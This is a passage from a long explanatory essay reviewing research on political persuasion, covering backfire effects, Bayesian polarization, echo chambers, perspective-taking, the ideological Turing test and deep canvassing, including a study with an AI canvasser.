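One of Coppock's examples is a newspaper article in which the Republican senator Rand Paul called for a flat tax. In an online sample, the article raised support on a seven-point scale by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. Among policy professionals in Washington, it raised support by 0.52 points for Republicans and 0.29 for Democrats, although the estimate for Democrats is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Ten days later, 80 percent of the effect remained among the online Republicans and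 58 percent among the online Democrats.

Coppock counts this as parallel movement because both parties moved the same way. But the online Republicans, who already favoured the flat tax more, moved twice as far, so the gap between the parties grew by about 0.6 points. An argument can therefore leave a society more divided even when it persuades people on both sides. The evidence for parallel updating is good evidence against backfire, but it doesn't guarantee that a gap will stay the same size.

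### When it is reasonable to move apart

Hardening need not be a failure of reasoning, as an invented example shows. A water company publishes a report that says a town's tap water is safe. Before reading it, Priya thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the water is safe, and Tom thinks there is a 0.4 probability. Both think the probability that the company would publish such a report is 0.8 if the water is safe and 0.2 if it isn't.

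Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, is easiest to apply with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. Each person multiplies their odds by 4:

Priya: 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and 1.5 × 4 = 6, which is a probability of 6/7 ≈ 0.86.

Tom: 0.4/0.6 ≈ 0.67, and 0.67 × 4 ≈ 2.67, which is a probability of about 0.73.

Both have moved by the same amount in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), where multiplying the odds by 4 means adding 1.39. They were 0.81 apart before the report and still are.

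In ordinary probabilities the gap has narrowed from 20 points to 13, but whether it narrows or widens depends on where people start. If Priya had started at 0.10 and Tom at 0.02, the same report would have moved them to about 0.31 and 0.08. The gap would have grown from 8 points to 23, even though both had treated the evidence fairly.

Now suppose Tom doesn't trust the company. He thinks it puts out reassuring reports mainly when it has something to hide, so he gives the report a probability of 0.3 if the water is safe and 0.6 if it isn't. The report halves his odds that the water is safe, from 0.67 to 0.33, so his probability that it is safe falls to 0.25.

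| | Priya | Tom | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| After it, if both trust the company | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| After it, if Tom thinks the company misleads | 0.86 | 0.25 | 0.61 |

The argument backfired on Tom, although he made no mistake in his reasoning. Whether his conclusion is right depends on whether he is right about the company. In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) analyse such cases with Bayesian networks, diagrams of how hypotheses and evidence depend on one another. They distinguish cases where two opposed people should both become surer, cases where both should become less sure, and cases where only one should. Their earlier simulations, in *Bayesian Belief Polarization* (2009), produced divergence fairly often. The simulations show that reasonable people could diverge in this way, but not how often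 real disagreements have this cause.

People rarely trust a source completely or not at all. Suppose that Priya and Tom agree on how an honest company would behave (0.8 and 0.2) and how a dishonest one would (0.3 and 0.6), and that honesty has nothing to do with whether the water is safe. If h is the probability that the company is honest, the report counts in favour of safe water when

0.8h + 0.3(1 − h) > 0.2h + 0.6(1 − h),

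which means when h is greater than one third. With these numbers, someone who gives the company a 40 percent chance of being honest moves slightly toward its claim, and someone who gives it 25 percent moves slightly away. Moderate suspicion therefore weakens an argument, but it takes deep suspicion to reverse one. This may be why so many experiments find small shifts toward the evidence and so few find backfire.

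Distrust can't justify becoming surer that the water is unsafe whatever the company does, because that would break Bayes' rule. Tom expects the company to publish its report with a probability of 0.48 (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6). If publication would lower his estimate that the water is safe from 0.40 to 0.25, then silence has to raise it to 0.54, because the average of the two new estimates, weighted by the probability of each outcome, must equal 0.40.

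In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, the philosopher Kevin Dorst criticises many accounts of rational polarization on the grounds that people's opinions often change in ways they could have predicted, for instance when they sort themselves into like-minded communities. In *Rational Polarization*, he argues that predictable polarization can still be rational, but only if we give up some standard Bayesian assumptions. The example of Priya and Tom explains how one report can divide people, but it doesn't justify a person who knows in advance which way every future report will push them.

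### Missing voices and distrusted voices

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen makes a similar distinction about communities. People in an epistemic bubble don't hear outside voices, often by accident, perhaps because their friends agree with them or their newspaper leaves things out. People in an echo chamber may hear outsiders constantly but have learned in advance not to trust them.

A person in a bubble lacks information and should learn from exposure to it, as the Fox News viewers did when they watched CNN. In an echo chamber, however, exposure may do nothing or make matters worse. If a trusted leader has warned that the mainstream press will attack the movement with lies, every critical article appears to confirm the warning, which makes the leader seem more reliable and the press less so.

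This could explain why experiments with the same basic design don't all get the same result, but it is hard to test. Few experiments measure how much people trust a source before showing it to them. Those who distrust outsiders most are unlikely to join a university's study, so the published results probably come mainly from people in bubbles.

Nguyen concludes that members of an echo chamber need a reason to trust an outsider before they need more facts. One example is Derek Black, who grew up in a prominent white nationalist family and left the movement after a Jewish fellow student began inviting Black to Shabbat dinners. A single story can't show how often this works, but it suggests that trust sometimes has to come first.

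### Are some people's politics more resistant to evidence?

Hardening might also depend on the person. Some psychologists think conservatives are especially rigid, others think the left and right are similarly rigid, and others think people at both extremes are the most rigid. Supporters of all three views worked together on *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025). They listed 44 ways researchers had measured rigidity, and the only one they all accepted was how far people change a belief after seeing evidence.

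Across two studies, 6,181 Americans rated the accuracy of political statements from 0 to 100. The statements came in pairs, one favoring each side. In one pair, the statements were that the American economy does better under Democratic presidents and that state economies do better under Republican governors. Each participant rated one statement from each pair, read that university research supported it, and rated it again.

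In the first study, 58 to 68 percent of participants moved toward the evidence, depending on the topic, and 18 to 25 percent moved away. Liberals moved by 20.4 points on average and conservatives by 17.7. In the second study, which included many more people from the political extremes, the averages were 14.7 for liberals and 12.8 for conservatives.

In the combined data, someone one standard deviation more conservative than another person changed their ratings by about 0.6 to 1 point less on a scale from −100 to 100. A one-standard-deviation difference in political extremism corresponded to a difference of 1 to 1.5 points. Differences between individuals accounted for about a quarter of the variation in how much people changed their ratings, but politics explained very little of those differences.

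The collaborators agreed on these numbers but accepted that some colleagues would read them as evidence that conservatives are more rigid, and others as evidence that the two sides are alike. The second reading is more useful for anyone planning a discussion, because a one-point difference on such a long scale is too small to act on.

Bowes and colleagues did not have a control group that rated the statements twice without seeing evidence. Some people may have raised their ratings because they thought the researchers wanted them to, and some who moved "away" may just have put the slider in a slightly different place. The researchers also deliberately chose universities that liberals and conservatives trusted about equally as the sources. If people move away from evidence because they distrust its source, this design removed the most likely cause of hardening. The results suggest that partisans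 respond alike to sources they trust, but not that they would respond alike to each other's politicians.

### When to expect hardening

The most direct evidence concerns tone. Velez and Liu suspected that earlier experiments had found no backfire because participants didn't care enough about the issues. They asked people to name a political position that mattered deeply to them, then had the language model GPT-3 write arguments against it. In the first experiment, with 1,782 people, certainty already averaged 97 out of 100. Participants dismissed opposing arguments in 25 percent of responses and supporting ones in 9 percent, but their positions did not harden. In the third experiment, a passionate but civil rebuttal weakened people's attitudes by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale.

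In their fourth experiment, Velez and Liu told the model to attack what the person had said. Someone who wanted free public universities might read that "it is time to stop expecting handouts". This time, people became 0.19 points more willing to defend their position in public and 0.18 points more willing to make sacrifices for it. The researchers had also switched measures, because so many people had scored at the top of the old ones that there was little room to detect hardening.

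A fifth experiment therefore compared the two tones on the new measures. Hostile arguments again made people more willing to bear costs, by 0.20 points, but this time had no effect on willingness to defend the position. Civil arguments reduced willingness to defend it by 0.22 points. They also raised willingness to bear costs by 0.09 points, which is not clearly different from either zero or the 0.20 for hostile arguments. So hostility probably hardens people, though the effect is small and appears on only some measures.

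Distrust of the source is the explanation with the best theoretical support, because it is the only condition under which even a careful reasoner should move away from a message. There are fewer direct tests. Guess and Coppock cite a 2015 study of political rumours in which Adam Berinsky found that information about a credible partisan source could prevent backfire.

Identity is the least certain of the three. Dan Kahan's theory of cultural cognition holds that people defend some factual claims, such as those about climate change, because the claims mark them as members of a group. Caring about an issue is not enough by itself to harden people's views, since Velez and Liu's civil arguments did not harden them. Group labels have a stronger effect. Coppock notes that when people learn that Republicans in Congress support a bill, Republican voters usually become more favourable to it and Democratic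 voters less favourable. The label moves the two groups in opposite directions, but it contains no argument.

Party labels seem to matter less when people also hear an argument. Velez and Liu cite a 2023 study by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand, in which persuasive messages worked almost as well on people who had learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Biden, disagreed with the message as on people who hadn't. Identity is therefore most likely to harden disagreement when people notice who is speaking and take in little else. This may have happened to some of the Republicans who scrolled past liberal politicians' tweets in 2017.

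## Does imagining or arguing the other side's case change minds?

People find it harder to dismiss an argument they thought of themselves than one posted by a politician they distrust. *Quick question or intensive inquiry*, a study of anti-alcohol posters, gives several reasons why people's own arguments persuade them. They scrutinise their own ideas less than other people's. Nobody is telling them what to think, so they feel no need to resist. They also tend to choose the reasons they find most convincing.

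Asking people to imagine an opponent's point of view, or to argue for it, seems like a way around distrust. The two are easy to confuse, but a person can picture an opponent's life and feelings without thinking of any reasons for the opponent's view, or the reverse. There is stronger evidence that arguing changes beliefs than that imagining does, and people who do both at once may change their beliefs less than people who only argue.

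### Whose shoes?

Experiments on imagining the other side's case have had mixed results. Tuller and colleagues (2015), in *Perspective taking and the moderation of extremity*, reported that taking an opponent's perspective can moderate people's views. But *Antidiscrimination Interventions, Political Ads on Transgender Rights, and Public Opinion* describes two undemanding exercises that did not change attitudes. In one, people read about refugees and considered how they would answer some questions if they were refugees. In the other, they looked at a photograph of someone from another group and tried to take that person's perspective. Other researchers have used much more demanding exercises, such as writing an essay or playing a 24-minute role-playing game. Some participants refuse these exercises or only half do them, which makes a weak result hard to interpret.

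In *Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion* (2019), Rhia Catapano, Zakary Tormala and Derek Rucker tested what happens when people imagine an opponent and then argue the opponent's case. Kellogg Insight's *How (Not) to Change Someone’s Mind* (2019) describes two of their three experiments. In one, they told 484 Reddit users who discussed politics on the site to prepare for a debate about universal health care with a 22-year-old man from Ohio who had the opposite ideology. Both the man and the debate were made up.

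Some participants listed reasons why someone might disagree with them about universal health care. Others first pictured the life, experiences and feelings of a man who disagreed with them, then listed reasons why he might hold his view. Everyone rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after. Ratings shifted by an average of 1.52 points among people who only listed reasons and 0.39 points among those who also pictured the man.

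An experiment on universal basic income, in which the 1,200 participants were not told to expect a debate, found a larger difference. Listing reasons shifted attitudes by 5.51 points, while taking the perspective of an opponent with a different ideology shifted them by 1.72. Attitudes shifted most among people who imagined someone who shared their ideology but disagreed with them about basic income.

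Catapano and colleagues think this happens because people choose different arguments when they picture an opponent. A liberal asked to argue against universal health care might worry that a future government would underfund the system and leave poor patients waiting. After picturing a conservative, the same person may write that people should pay their own way, which sounds conservative but is unlikely to persuade a liberal. Tormala told Waikar (2019), in *Why Putting Yourself in Their Shoes Might Backfire*, that the arguments people produce without imagining an opponent "speak my language".

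The support for this explanation is incomplete. Reddit users who pictured the opponent said their arguments fitted their own values less well, but the difference in ratings was small (3.27 and 3.53 out of 7). The result for opponents with the same ideology is better evidence, because the researchers varied the opponent's values directly. But Rucker suggested to Kellogg Insight that this result could have another cause, which is that people dislike disagreeing with their own side and may simply adjust their opinion to fit the group.

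The word "backfire" in the title of Waikar's article is also too strong. Tormala told Waikar that imagining the opponent "didn't polarize people further" and only undid the benefit of listing arguments. Everyone in the two experiments listed arguments, so the results don't show what imagining does by itself. The experiments also had no group that only answered the same question twice, so some of the 1.52-point shift may be regression to the mean.

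The effect of perspective-taking may also depend on which side of a conflict a person is on. *Attitudes in an interpersonal context*, a 2022 review, describes an experiment in which Israelis and Palestinians talked to each other. The Israelis' attitudes became less extreme when they took the Palestinians' perspective, while the Palestinians' became less extreme when an Israeli listened to them. The proposed explanation is that the two groups differ in power. If that is right, an exercise that asks both sides to do the same thing may suit only one of them.

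### Why imagination is a poor guide

Most people expect perspective-taking to help them understand others. Eyal and colleagues described several of their tests to 336 people and asked who would do better, participants who tried to take the other person's perspective or participants with no special instructions. About 68 percent chose the perspective-takers, and 16 percent chose the other group.

The tests included reading emotions from faces and postures, telling real smiles from fake ones, spotting lies and predicting what a partner would like. Over the 25 experiments, perspective-taking lowered accuracy by 0.23 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.13 to 0.32. Results varied between experiments. In the fake-smile test, perspective-takers did significantly worse in one experiment and significantly better in a repeat. It is safer to conclude that telling people to take another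 person's perspective doesn't improve their accuracy than that it always reduces it.

People normally rely on their own opinions when they guess someone else's. Perspective-taking can weaken this habit, but whatever they rely on instead may be less accurate. Married couples often agree, for example, so people can guess a spouse's opinion fairly well by assuming it matches their own, and they may guess less accurately if they stop.

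Political opponents are different because they are known to disagree, so relying less on one's own opinion should help when guessing what an opponent thinks about the disputed issue. Eyal and colleagues did not test this case. But people who stop assuming that an opponent thinks like them may rely on a stereotype instead. In *Be Mindwise*, an extract from a 2014 book, Nicholas Epley, one of the researchers, gives the following example from an earlier study.

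In one experiment, four people in each session represented fishing groups that shared a stock of cod, which would collapse if everyone caught as much as they could. They discussed a fair solution for 25 minutes, then each decided how much to catch the following year. In some sessions, participants first considered what each of the others would think was fair. These participants became more suspicious and took more fish, and their stocks collapsed fastest. They had expected the others to be selfish, and thinking harder about the others' point of view strengthened that expectation.

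Asking people what they think works much better than trying to imagine it. In their last experiment, Eyal and colleagues had one partner in each of 104 couples predict the other's answers to 20 statements, such as "I like to pay cash whenever possible". Those without special instructions got an average of 4.9 exactly right. Those who first wrote about a day in their partner's life got 4.0, and those who spent five minutes asking their partner about the statements got 8.6. People who could ask about only half of the statements improved only on that half.

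The couples had little idea how well they had done. On average, people without instructions thought they had got 12.6 right, those who imagined their partner's day thought 13.5, and those who asked thought 14.8. Across all the experiments, though, perspective-taking did not reliably raise confidence, so the Nautilus quotation about rising confidence describes only some of them.

People find it especially hard to imagine not knowing something, so they tend to assume that others know what they know. Psychologists call this the curse of knowledge. *Political polarization* (Beattie and Beattie, 2023) found that partisans in Hong Kong and the United States overestimated how many of their opponents had heard the stories that their own side's media covered. This makes opponents look worse than they are. A Fox News viewer who assumes that everyone has heard a story may conclude that Democrats don't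 care about it, even though CNN has barely mentioned it.

In another study, Beattie and Beattie found that people who learned a new fact supporting their opinion then rated their opponents more negatively. They also cite earlier research in which telling people to take someone else's perspective did not reduce the curse of knowledge. But a short explanation of why people with different information might disagree did lead participants to judge an opponent more kindly. Beattie and Beattie did not preregister their designs and analyses, so these results need repeating.

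Imagining the other side's perspective may work better when people can draw on what others tell them. Muradova (2020) argues in *Seeing the other side* that citizens in a deliberative forum come to imagine other people's lives because they hear varied views and a mix of facts and personal stories. Canvassing experiments have compared imagining a person's situation with hearing about it from that person.

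### Empathy can take sides

Imagining someone's situation often makes people feel compassion for them, but not equally for everyone. Simas, Clifford and Kirkland (2020), in *How Empathic Concern Fuels Political Polarization*, found that Americans with more empathic concern (a tendency to feel compassion for people in trouble) were more affectively polarized. In an experiment, people high in empathic concern also showed more partisan bias when judging a contentious political event. They seem to have felt compassion mainly for their own side.

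These findings are about how empathic people generally are, so they don't show that asking someone to empathise with an opponent increases hostility. In *Belief in the Utility of Cross-Partisan Empathy Reduces Partisan Animosity and Facilitates Political Persuasion*, Santos, Voelkel and colleagues (2022) studied beliefs about whether empathy is useful, which are easier to change than how empathic someone is. People who came to see empathy with opponents as a political strength were less affectively polarized than those who came to see it as a weakness. An organiser might therefore do better to explain why understanding opponents is useful than to appeal for more compassion in general.

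Perspective-taking may also need to be part of a broader way of thinking. In *Wise reasoning, intergroup positivity, and attitude polarization across contexts*, Brienza, Kung and Chao (2021) studied "wise reasoning", which combines perspective-taking with recognising the limits of one's knowledge, considering the context and weighing different interests. In five surveys, people who reasoned this way about a conflict were warmer toward the other group. At a Canadian university, this held for heterosexual Christians' feelings toward gay people and for lesbian, gay and bisexual students' feelings toward Christians. The surveys can't show whether the reasoning caused the warmth, because people who already like the other group may find it easier to reason this way. Brienza and colleagues also ran two experiments with a brief online exercise, and they regard the results as initial evidence of a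 causal effect.

### Arguing for an assigned side

People can also question their own side's case without imagining another person. Lord, Lepper and Preston tested this in *Considering the Opposite* (1984), a follow-up to the death penalty experiment. They asked some participants to consider, at each step, whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. They told others to be as fair and unbiased as possible. The first instruction reduced biased assimilation more than the second.

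This makes sense because people who judge evidence unfairly usually think they are being fair, so telling them to be unbiased gives them nothing new to do. Asking them to imagine the opposite result gives them something specific to check. For example, a death penalty supporter who dismisses a study because it compared only a few states has to ask whether the same flaw would have mattered if the study had found deterrence. The supporter doesn't need to like opponents or know much about them to do this.

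Debating goes further than imagining a side's case, because a debater has to argue it as well as possible. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) studied international debating competitions where the organisers assign sides at random. Debaters came to believe factual claims that favoured their assigned side and became more confident in that side's position. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they remained after an hour of hearing arguments from both sides, and when debaters were offered ten times as much money for accurate answers.

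Debaters were assigned sides at random, so their assignments were no evidence of who was right. The difference in beliefs between the two sides was therefore a bias, even if individual debaters also learned something true while preparing. Experienced debaters know they could just as easily have been on the other side, and they still came to believe their own case.

Arguing for a side can widen or narrow a disagreement, depending on which side each person argues for. Suppose one person gives a policy 70 out of 100, another gives it 30, and arguing for a side moves a person 5 points toward it. If each argues for their own view, they end up at 75 and 25, and the gap grows from 40 points to 50. If they swap sides, they end up at 65 and 35, and the gap shrinks to 30. An ordinary debate between committed opponents may therefore harden disagreement even if neither person reacts badly to what the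 other says.

Swapping sides narrows the gap in this example, though it doesn't necessarily bring either person closer to the truth. The 5-point shift is invented, and a convinced opponent of a policy might move less than a competitive debater with no strong view on the motion.

### What does the ideological Turing test measure?

Caplan devised the ideological Turing test in response to the economist Paul Krugman, who had suggested that liberals understand conservatives better than conservatives understand liberals. If so, liberals should be better at passing for conservatives than conservatives are at passing for liberals.

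In their experiment on Brexit, vaccines and veganism, Brand and colleagues asked people to imitate the other side's arguments. They told vegans, for example, to imagine chatting with a non-vegan and write what that person might say. Ten people from each side then rated every argument from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

The study had two rules for passing. Under the relative rule, an imitation had to score at least as high as the average genuine argument, rounded to the nearest whole number. Vegans gave genuine vegan arguments an average of 6.00, so an imitation vegan argument needed a 6 ("agree"). Non-vegans gave their own side's arguments an average of 4.49, which rounds to 4, so an imitation non-vegan argument could pass with a 4 ("neither agree nor disagree"). Under the absolute rule, every imitation needed a 6 or a 7.

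| Writers | Side they imitated | Average rating of genuine arguments | Average rating of imitations | Passed, relative rule | Passed, absolute rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Non-vegans | 4.49 | 4.46 | 71% | 32% |
| Non-vegans | Vegans | 6.00 | 5.81 | 71% | 71% |
| Vaccine supporters | Vaccine opponents | 5.57 | 5.00 | 54% | 49% |
| Vaccine opponents | Vaccine supporters | 5.96 | 5.21 | 54% | 54% |
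| Brexit supporters | Brexit opponents | 5.12 | 4.88 | 64% | 46% |
| Brexit opponents | Brexit supporters | 5.23 | 4.97 | 66% | 44% |

Vegans look much worse at the test than non-vegans under the absolute rule, even though their imitations scored almost exactly as well as genuine non-vegan arguments. Non-vegans themselves didn't find those genuine arguments very convincing. The averages are a better guide than the pass rates because they don't depend on a cut-off. They suggest people imitated the other side very well on veganism, slightly less well on Brexit and least well on vaccines. Under the relative rule, Brand and colleagues didn't find either side clearly better on any topic.

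The test was also easier in some ways than Caplan's. Raters said whether they agreed with an argument, not whether a true believer had written it, and the arguments were short reasons rather than a full case. The researchers also rewrote the arguments in the first person and removed the insults, so a writer could pass while despising the people they were imitating. For example, one writer had described vaccine opponents as "idiots" who think they will become magnetic, and raters saw only the claim about becoming magnetic.

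People who said they often researched the topic, or often discussed it with people who disagreed, were no more likely to pass under the relative rule. On veganism, they were less likely to pass under the absolute rule, but this doesn't show that discussion reduces understanding, because vegans probably discuss veganism more than non-vegans do and the absolute rule counted against vegans. Still, the results give no support to the idea that frequent argument produces a good grasp of the other side's reasons.

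### Does passing change anyone?

Those who passed thought somewhat better of their opponents, but the link was usually weak. On Brexit, 41 percent of those who passed rejected the idea that their opponents are ignorant, compared with 38 percent of those who failed. The large difference on veganism appeared only with the absolute rule, under which non-vegans passed far more often than vegans. If non-vegans were also less inclined to call the other side immoral, the difference may be due more to which group people belonged to than to how well they understood their opponents.

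Brand and colleagues asked people what they thought of their opponents before asking them to write any arguments, so writing the arguments can't have improved those opinions. People may have judged the other side more kindly because they already understood it, or they may have tried harder to represent it well because they already judged it kindly. The researchers did not ask about opponents in the vaccine study, so there is no evidence on this from the topic where imitation was hardest.

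The experiments by Catapano and colleagues give reason to doubt that passing would change many people's positions. A writer passes by giving reasons that opponents accept, whether or not the writer finds them persuasive, but self-persuasion works best when people choose reasons that fit their own values. Someone who hopes to become more open-minded might do better to ask "what would make me doubt my view?" than "what would they say?", although the second question is more useful for understanding opponents.

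In a proper test, researchers would train a random half of participants until they could state the other side's case in a way that opponents accepted as fair. The rest would spend the same time on their own side's case, and researchers would measure everyone's positions and feelings some weeks later. The experiment by Gamba and colleagues comes closer to this than the one on Brexit, vaccines and veganism. People who had defended the opposite position showed less animosity than those who had defended their own. But the experiment had only about 50 people for each combination of position and format, too few to measure modest differences precisely.

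Passing may also do more for the person whose view is being described than for the person describing it. *Social perspective-taking as a catalyst to building common ground between opposing parties* reports an experiment in which a fictional expert disagreed with 558 American adults about a polarizing policy. Participants felt they had more in common with the expert when the expert acknowledged that their reasoning was sensible or that their intentions were good. This was also a compliment, so it isn't clear how much of the effect came from being understood. An accurate summary without the praise, such as AI-risk believers and sceptics have tried to write of each other's views, might have a smaller effect.

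## Why does deep canvassing change attitudes, and how far?

In deep canvassing, canvassers ask strangers for their views instead of imagining them, the approach that worked for couples in the last experiment by Eyal and colleagues. The conversations last about ten minutes and usually change attitudes only slightly, but in several experiments the change has lasted three months or more, longer than the effect of watching CNN on Fox News viewers.

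### What happens on the doorstep

*Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) describes a typical script, which campaigners used to change attitudes toward unauthorized immigrants. The canvasser arrives unannounced, asks for a particular voter, and asks where they stand on an immigration policy and what they see on each side of it. Canvassers are trained to listen to the answer with curiosity and not to criticise it, even if it is hostile to immigrants.

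The canvasser then tells a story about an immigrant they know, or about themselves if they are one, and asks about the voter's own experience with immigrants. The canvasser also asks about a time when someone showed the voter compassion they really needed. The campaigners had spent about six weeks testing prompts on other voters. They rejected one about a time when the voter had shown compassion to someone else, because it did less to help people understand what immigrants go through.

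The canvasser then uses questions to connect the voter's story to the issue. For example, a voter might remember a boss who kept paying them through a long illness. The canvasser could ask what would have happened without that help, and whether an immigrant family might need something similar. Ideally, the voter draws the conclusion and says it aloud. The canvasser also corrects common misconceptions and explains why they support immigrants. At the end, they ask whether the conversation changed the voter's mind, and why.

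Kalla and Broockman based this approach on the theory that people resist persuasion to protect their self-image, since changing their minds can mean admitting a mistake or feel like giving in to manipulation. People can also rebut an argument more easily than a story about a neighbour. Someone who hears that immigrants are a small share of the population, for example, can answer that they still compete for jobs. A canvasser who listens without judgment should make it even easier for people to reconsider.

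### A fabricated study and a real one

The first famous evidence for the method was fraudulent. In 2014, *Science* published a paper by Michael LaCour and Donald Green on the Los Angeles LGBT Center's canvassing about same-sex marriage. Gay rights campaigners around the world took it as a model. *Gay persuasion update* (2016) recounts that one author had made up the data and the other had to retract the paper. According to The Monkey Cage's *How do you soften attitudes about transgender people?* (2016), David Broockman and Joshua Kalla helped uncover the fraud and then ran their own study.

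Broockman and Kalla (2016) worked with the same Los Angeles organisation and a local group in Miami, where the county had recently banned discrimination against transgender people. They wrote to 68,378 registered voters, inviting them to take a series of online surveys that appeared unrelated to the canvassing, and 1,825 answered the first one. They randomly assigned each household to a conversation about transgender people or a placebo conversation about recycling. As in the voting study with recycling calls, they then compared only the people they reached, in this case the 501 who answered the door.

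People who had the conversation about transgender people rated them about 10 points more warmly on the feeling thermometer than people who had talked about recycling. That difference is larger than the 8.5-point rise in Americans' average rating of gay men and lesbians between 1998 and 2012. On a broader index of acceptance, the difference persisted in all four follow-up surveys, the last of which took place three months after the conversation. The conversations worked on both Democrats and Republicans, and canvassers were effective whether or not they were transgender.

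The evidence on the anti-discrimination law is less clear. In the first two follow-up surveys, the canvassed and placebo groups supported it equally. Broockman and Kalla suspected that many people in the placebo group didn't know what "transgender" meant, so they registered a plan to define the word in the next survey. With the definition, the canvassed group was 0.36 points more supportive on a scale from −3 to 3. The difference was 0.40 points just after everyone watched an advertisement attacking such laws, and 0.30 at three months. But these last two results are significant only in a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction.

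Canvassers told voters what the word meant, showed them a video with arguments on both sides, asked for their views and asked about times when others had judged them for being different. Any of these could have changed the voters' attitudes.

### Taking the conversation apart

Kalla and Broockman's three later experiments, reported in the 2019 paper, tested which parts of deep canvassing mattered. Across seven American locations, 230 canvassers reached 6,869 voters. The immigration experiment took place in Tennessee and California before the 2018 midterm elections, while President Trump was warning voters about a caravan of migrants. One group of voters had the full conversation, a second had a version with the same corrections and arguments but no exchange of stories, and a third had a short placebo conversation.

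The full conversation improved attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations on average, and much of the effect remained about four and a half months later. The effect of the version without stories was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. The difference between the two versions was itself statistically significant.

The full conversation also lasted longer, 11 minutes compared with 5. Kalla and Broockman did not want to lengthen the shorter one with extra arguments, because those might have had their own effect. They point out that longer conversations were no more effective in their next experiment.

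That experiment involved 1,858 voters in four cities and was about transgender people. In one version, canvassers showed a video on their phones in which a transgender woman describes a restaurant manager trying to make her use the men's toilet, until other customers stepped in. In the other, they showed the same video, told their own stories and asked for the voter's. Both versions had an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, but the comparison between them was imprecise, so the additional stories may still have made some difference.

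Kalla and Broockman separated the possible causes more fully in their 2023 paper, which covers three field studies and a survey experiment. They distinguished three narrative strategies:

- Analogic perspective-taking. The voter remembers an experience of their own that resembles the other group's situation, such as needing compassion.
- Vicarious perspective-giving. The voter tells the story of someone they know who belongs to the group.
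- Perspective-getting. The voter hears a story about a member of the group.

In the field studies, leaving out the prompts for analogic perspective-taking and vicarious perspective-giving did not weaken the effect. Conversations with only perspective-getting, in which people hear someone else's story, durably reduced prejudice. This fits the mixed results of exercises that ask people to imagine someone else's situation, since a story gives them details they might not be able to imagine.

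Listening mattered less than the theory predicted. *Listen for a change?* reports an experiment in which trained canvassers had ten-minute video conversations about unauthorized immigration with 1,485 Americans. The researchers randomly varied whether the canvasser told a story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser listened attentively and without judgment. The story reduced prejudice and changed policy attitudes, and these changes were still detectable five weeks later. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser and think more about the conversation, but the story was just as persuasive without it.

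Good listening might still help keep voters in the conversation, even if it doesn't make the story more persuasive. People in the video experiment had signed up to take part, while a voter at the door can end the conversation at any time. In the immigration experiment, about 70 percent of the voters whom canvassers reached for the full conversation stayed until the end.

### How large are the effects?

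The table gives the average effect on attitudes in standard deviations, combining all the follow-up surveys in each study. "All reached" covers everyone who identified themselves at the door or on the phone, and "conversation started" covers those who went on to give their opinion.

| Study and version | All reached | Conversation started | Last survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broockman and Kalla, Miami | 0.16 | 0.22 | 3 months |
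| Kalla and Broockman, immigration, full version | 0.08 | 0.12 | 3 to 6 months |
| The same, without stories | 0.02 | 0.03 | 3 to 6 months |
| Transgender people, video and personal stories | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, video only | 0.08 | 0.10 | 1 month |
| Transgender people, by telephone | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1 month |

An effect of 0.08 is small. If attitudes follow a bell curve, it moves the average person from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. In the immigration experiment, the share of pro-immigrant policies that people strongly supported rose from 29 to 33 percent. The share they supported at all rose by only 2.2 points, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. So part of the gain probably came from mild supporters becoming firmer rather than opponents changing sides.

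Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that a campaign would need a very large number of conversations to move public opinion noticeably, but they also note that most doorstep persuasion has no lasting effect.

The later effects were at most half the size of the one in Miami. One likely reason is that the Miami campaigners knew the method well, while none of the seven organisations in the later experiments had tried it before. Broockman told Stanford's business school that canvassers' experience seemed to matter most. However, first-time canvassers also changed attitudes in Miami, and the size of an effect in a study of 501 people is uncertain, so the Miami estimate may have been too high.

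### Other subjects, and an AI canvasser

Deep canvassing doesn't work on every subject. Kalla and Broockman mention an earlier experiment on abortion in which it failed to persuade people. They are also unsure whether it would work on climate change, where people have fewer personal stories to share.

In *Can Deep Canvassing Promote Anti-Carceral Attitudes?* (2025), Brock‐Petroshius and Gilens had canvassers talk to voters about reducing the number of people in jail. Half of these conversations explicitly discussed anti-Black racism. Both kinds of conversation increased support for the reduction a week later, so discussing racism did not cause a backlash. But the effects held up less well after people heard a counter-message, and after six months. In Miami, by contrast, the effect seemed to persist after an attack advertisement. Perhaps a story about a person does more to sustain warmth toward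 a group than to sustain support for a policy with obvious possible downsides, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

*Reducing Prejudice Towards Refugees in Uganda* (Larson and Lewis, 2024) found that perspective-taking made people warmer toward refugees in the short term. The warmth also spread to households in the control group. If this happens elsewhere, comparing treated people with their neighbours will make the effect look smaller than it is.

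Canvassing is expensive, so researchers have also tried it with AI. In *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, Costello, Pennycook and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 American adults to a conversation with a language model about immigration or a similarly structured one about smartphones. The immigration conversation reduced prejudice by 0.12 standard deviations and increased support for pro-immigration policies by 0.14. Five weeks later, during the 2024 election campaign, prejudice was still 2.56 points lower on a 100-point scale.

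These effects are about as large as those of the human canvassers, although people who sign up for an online study may be easier to persuade than strangers at their front doors. Attitudes changed most when the model asked about the participant's experience with immigrants, the participant said they had none, and the model then told an immigrant's story. Exchanges that only gave information did not predict change. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to these exchanges, and those who said they had no experience may already have been more open.

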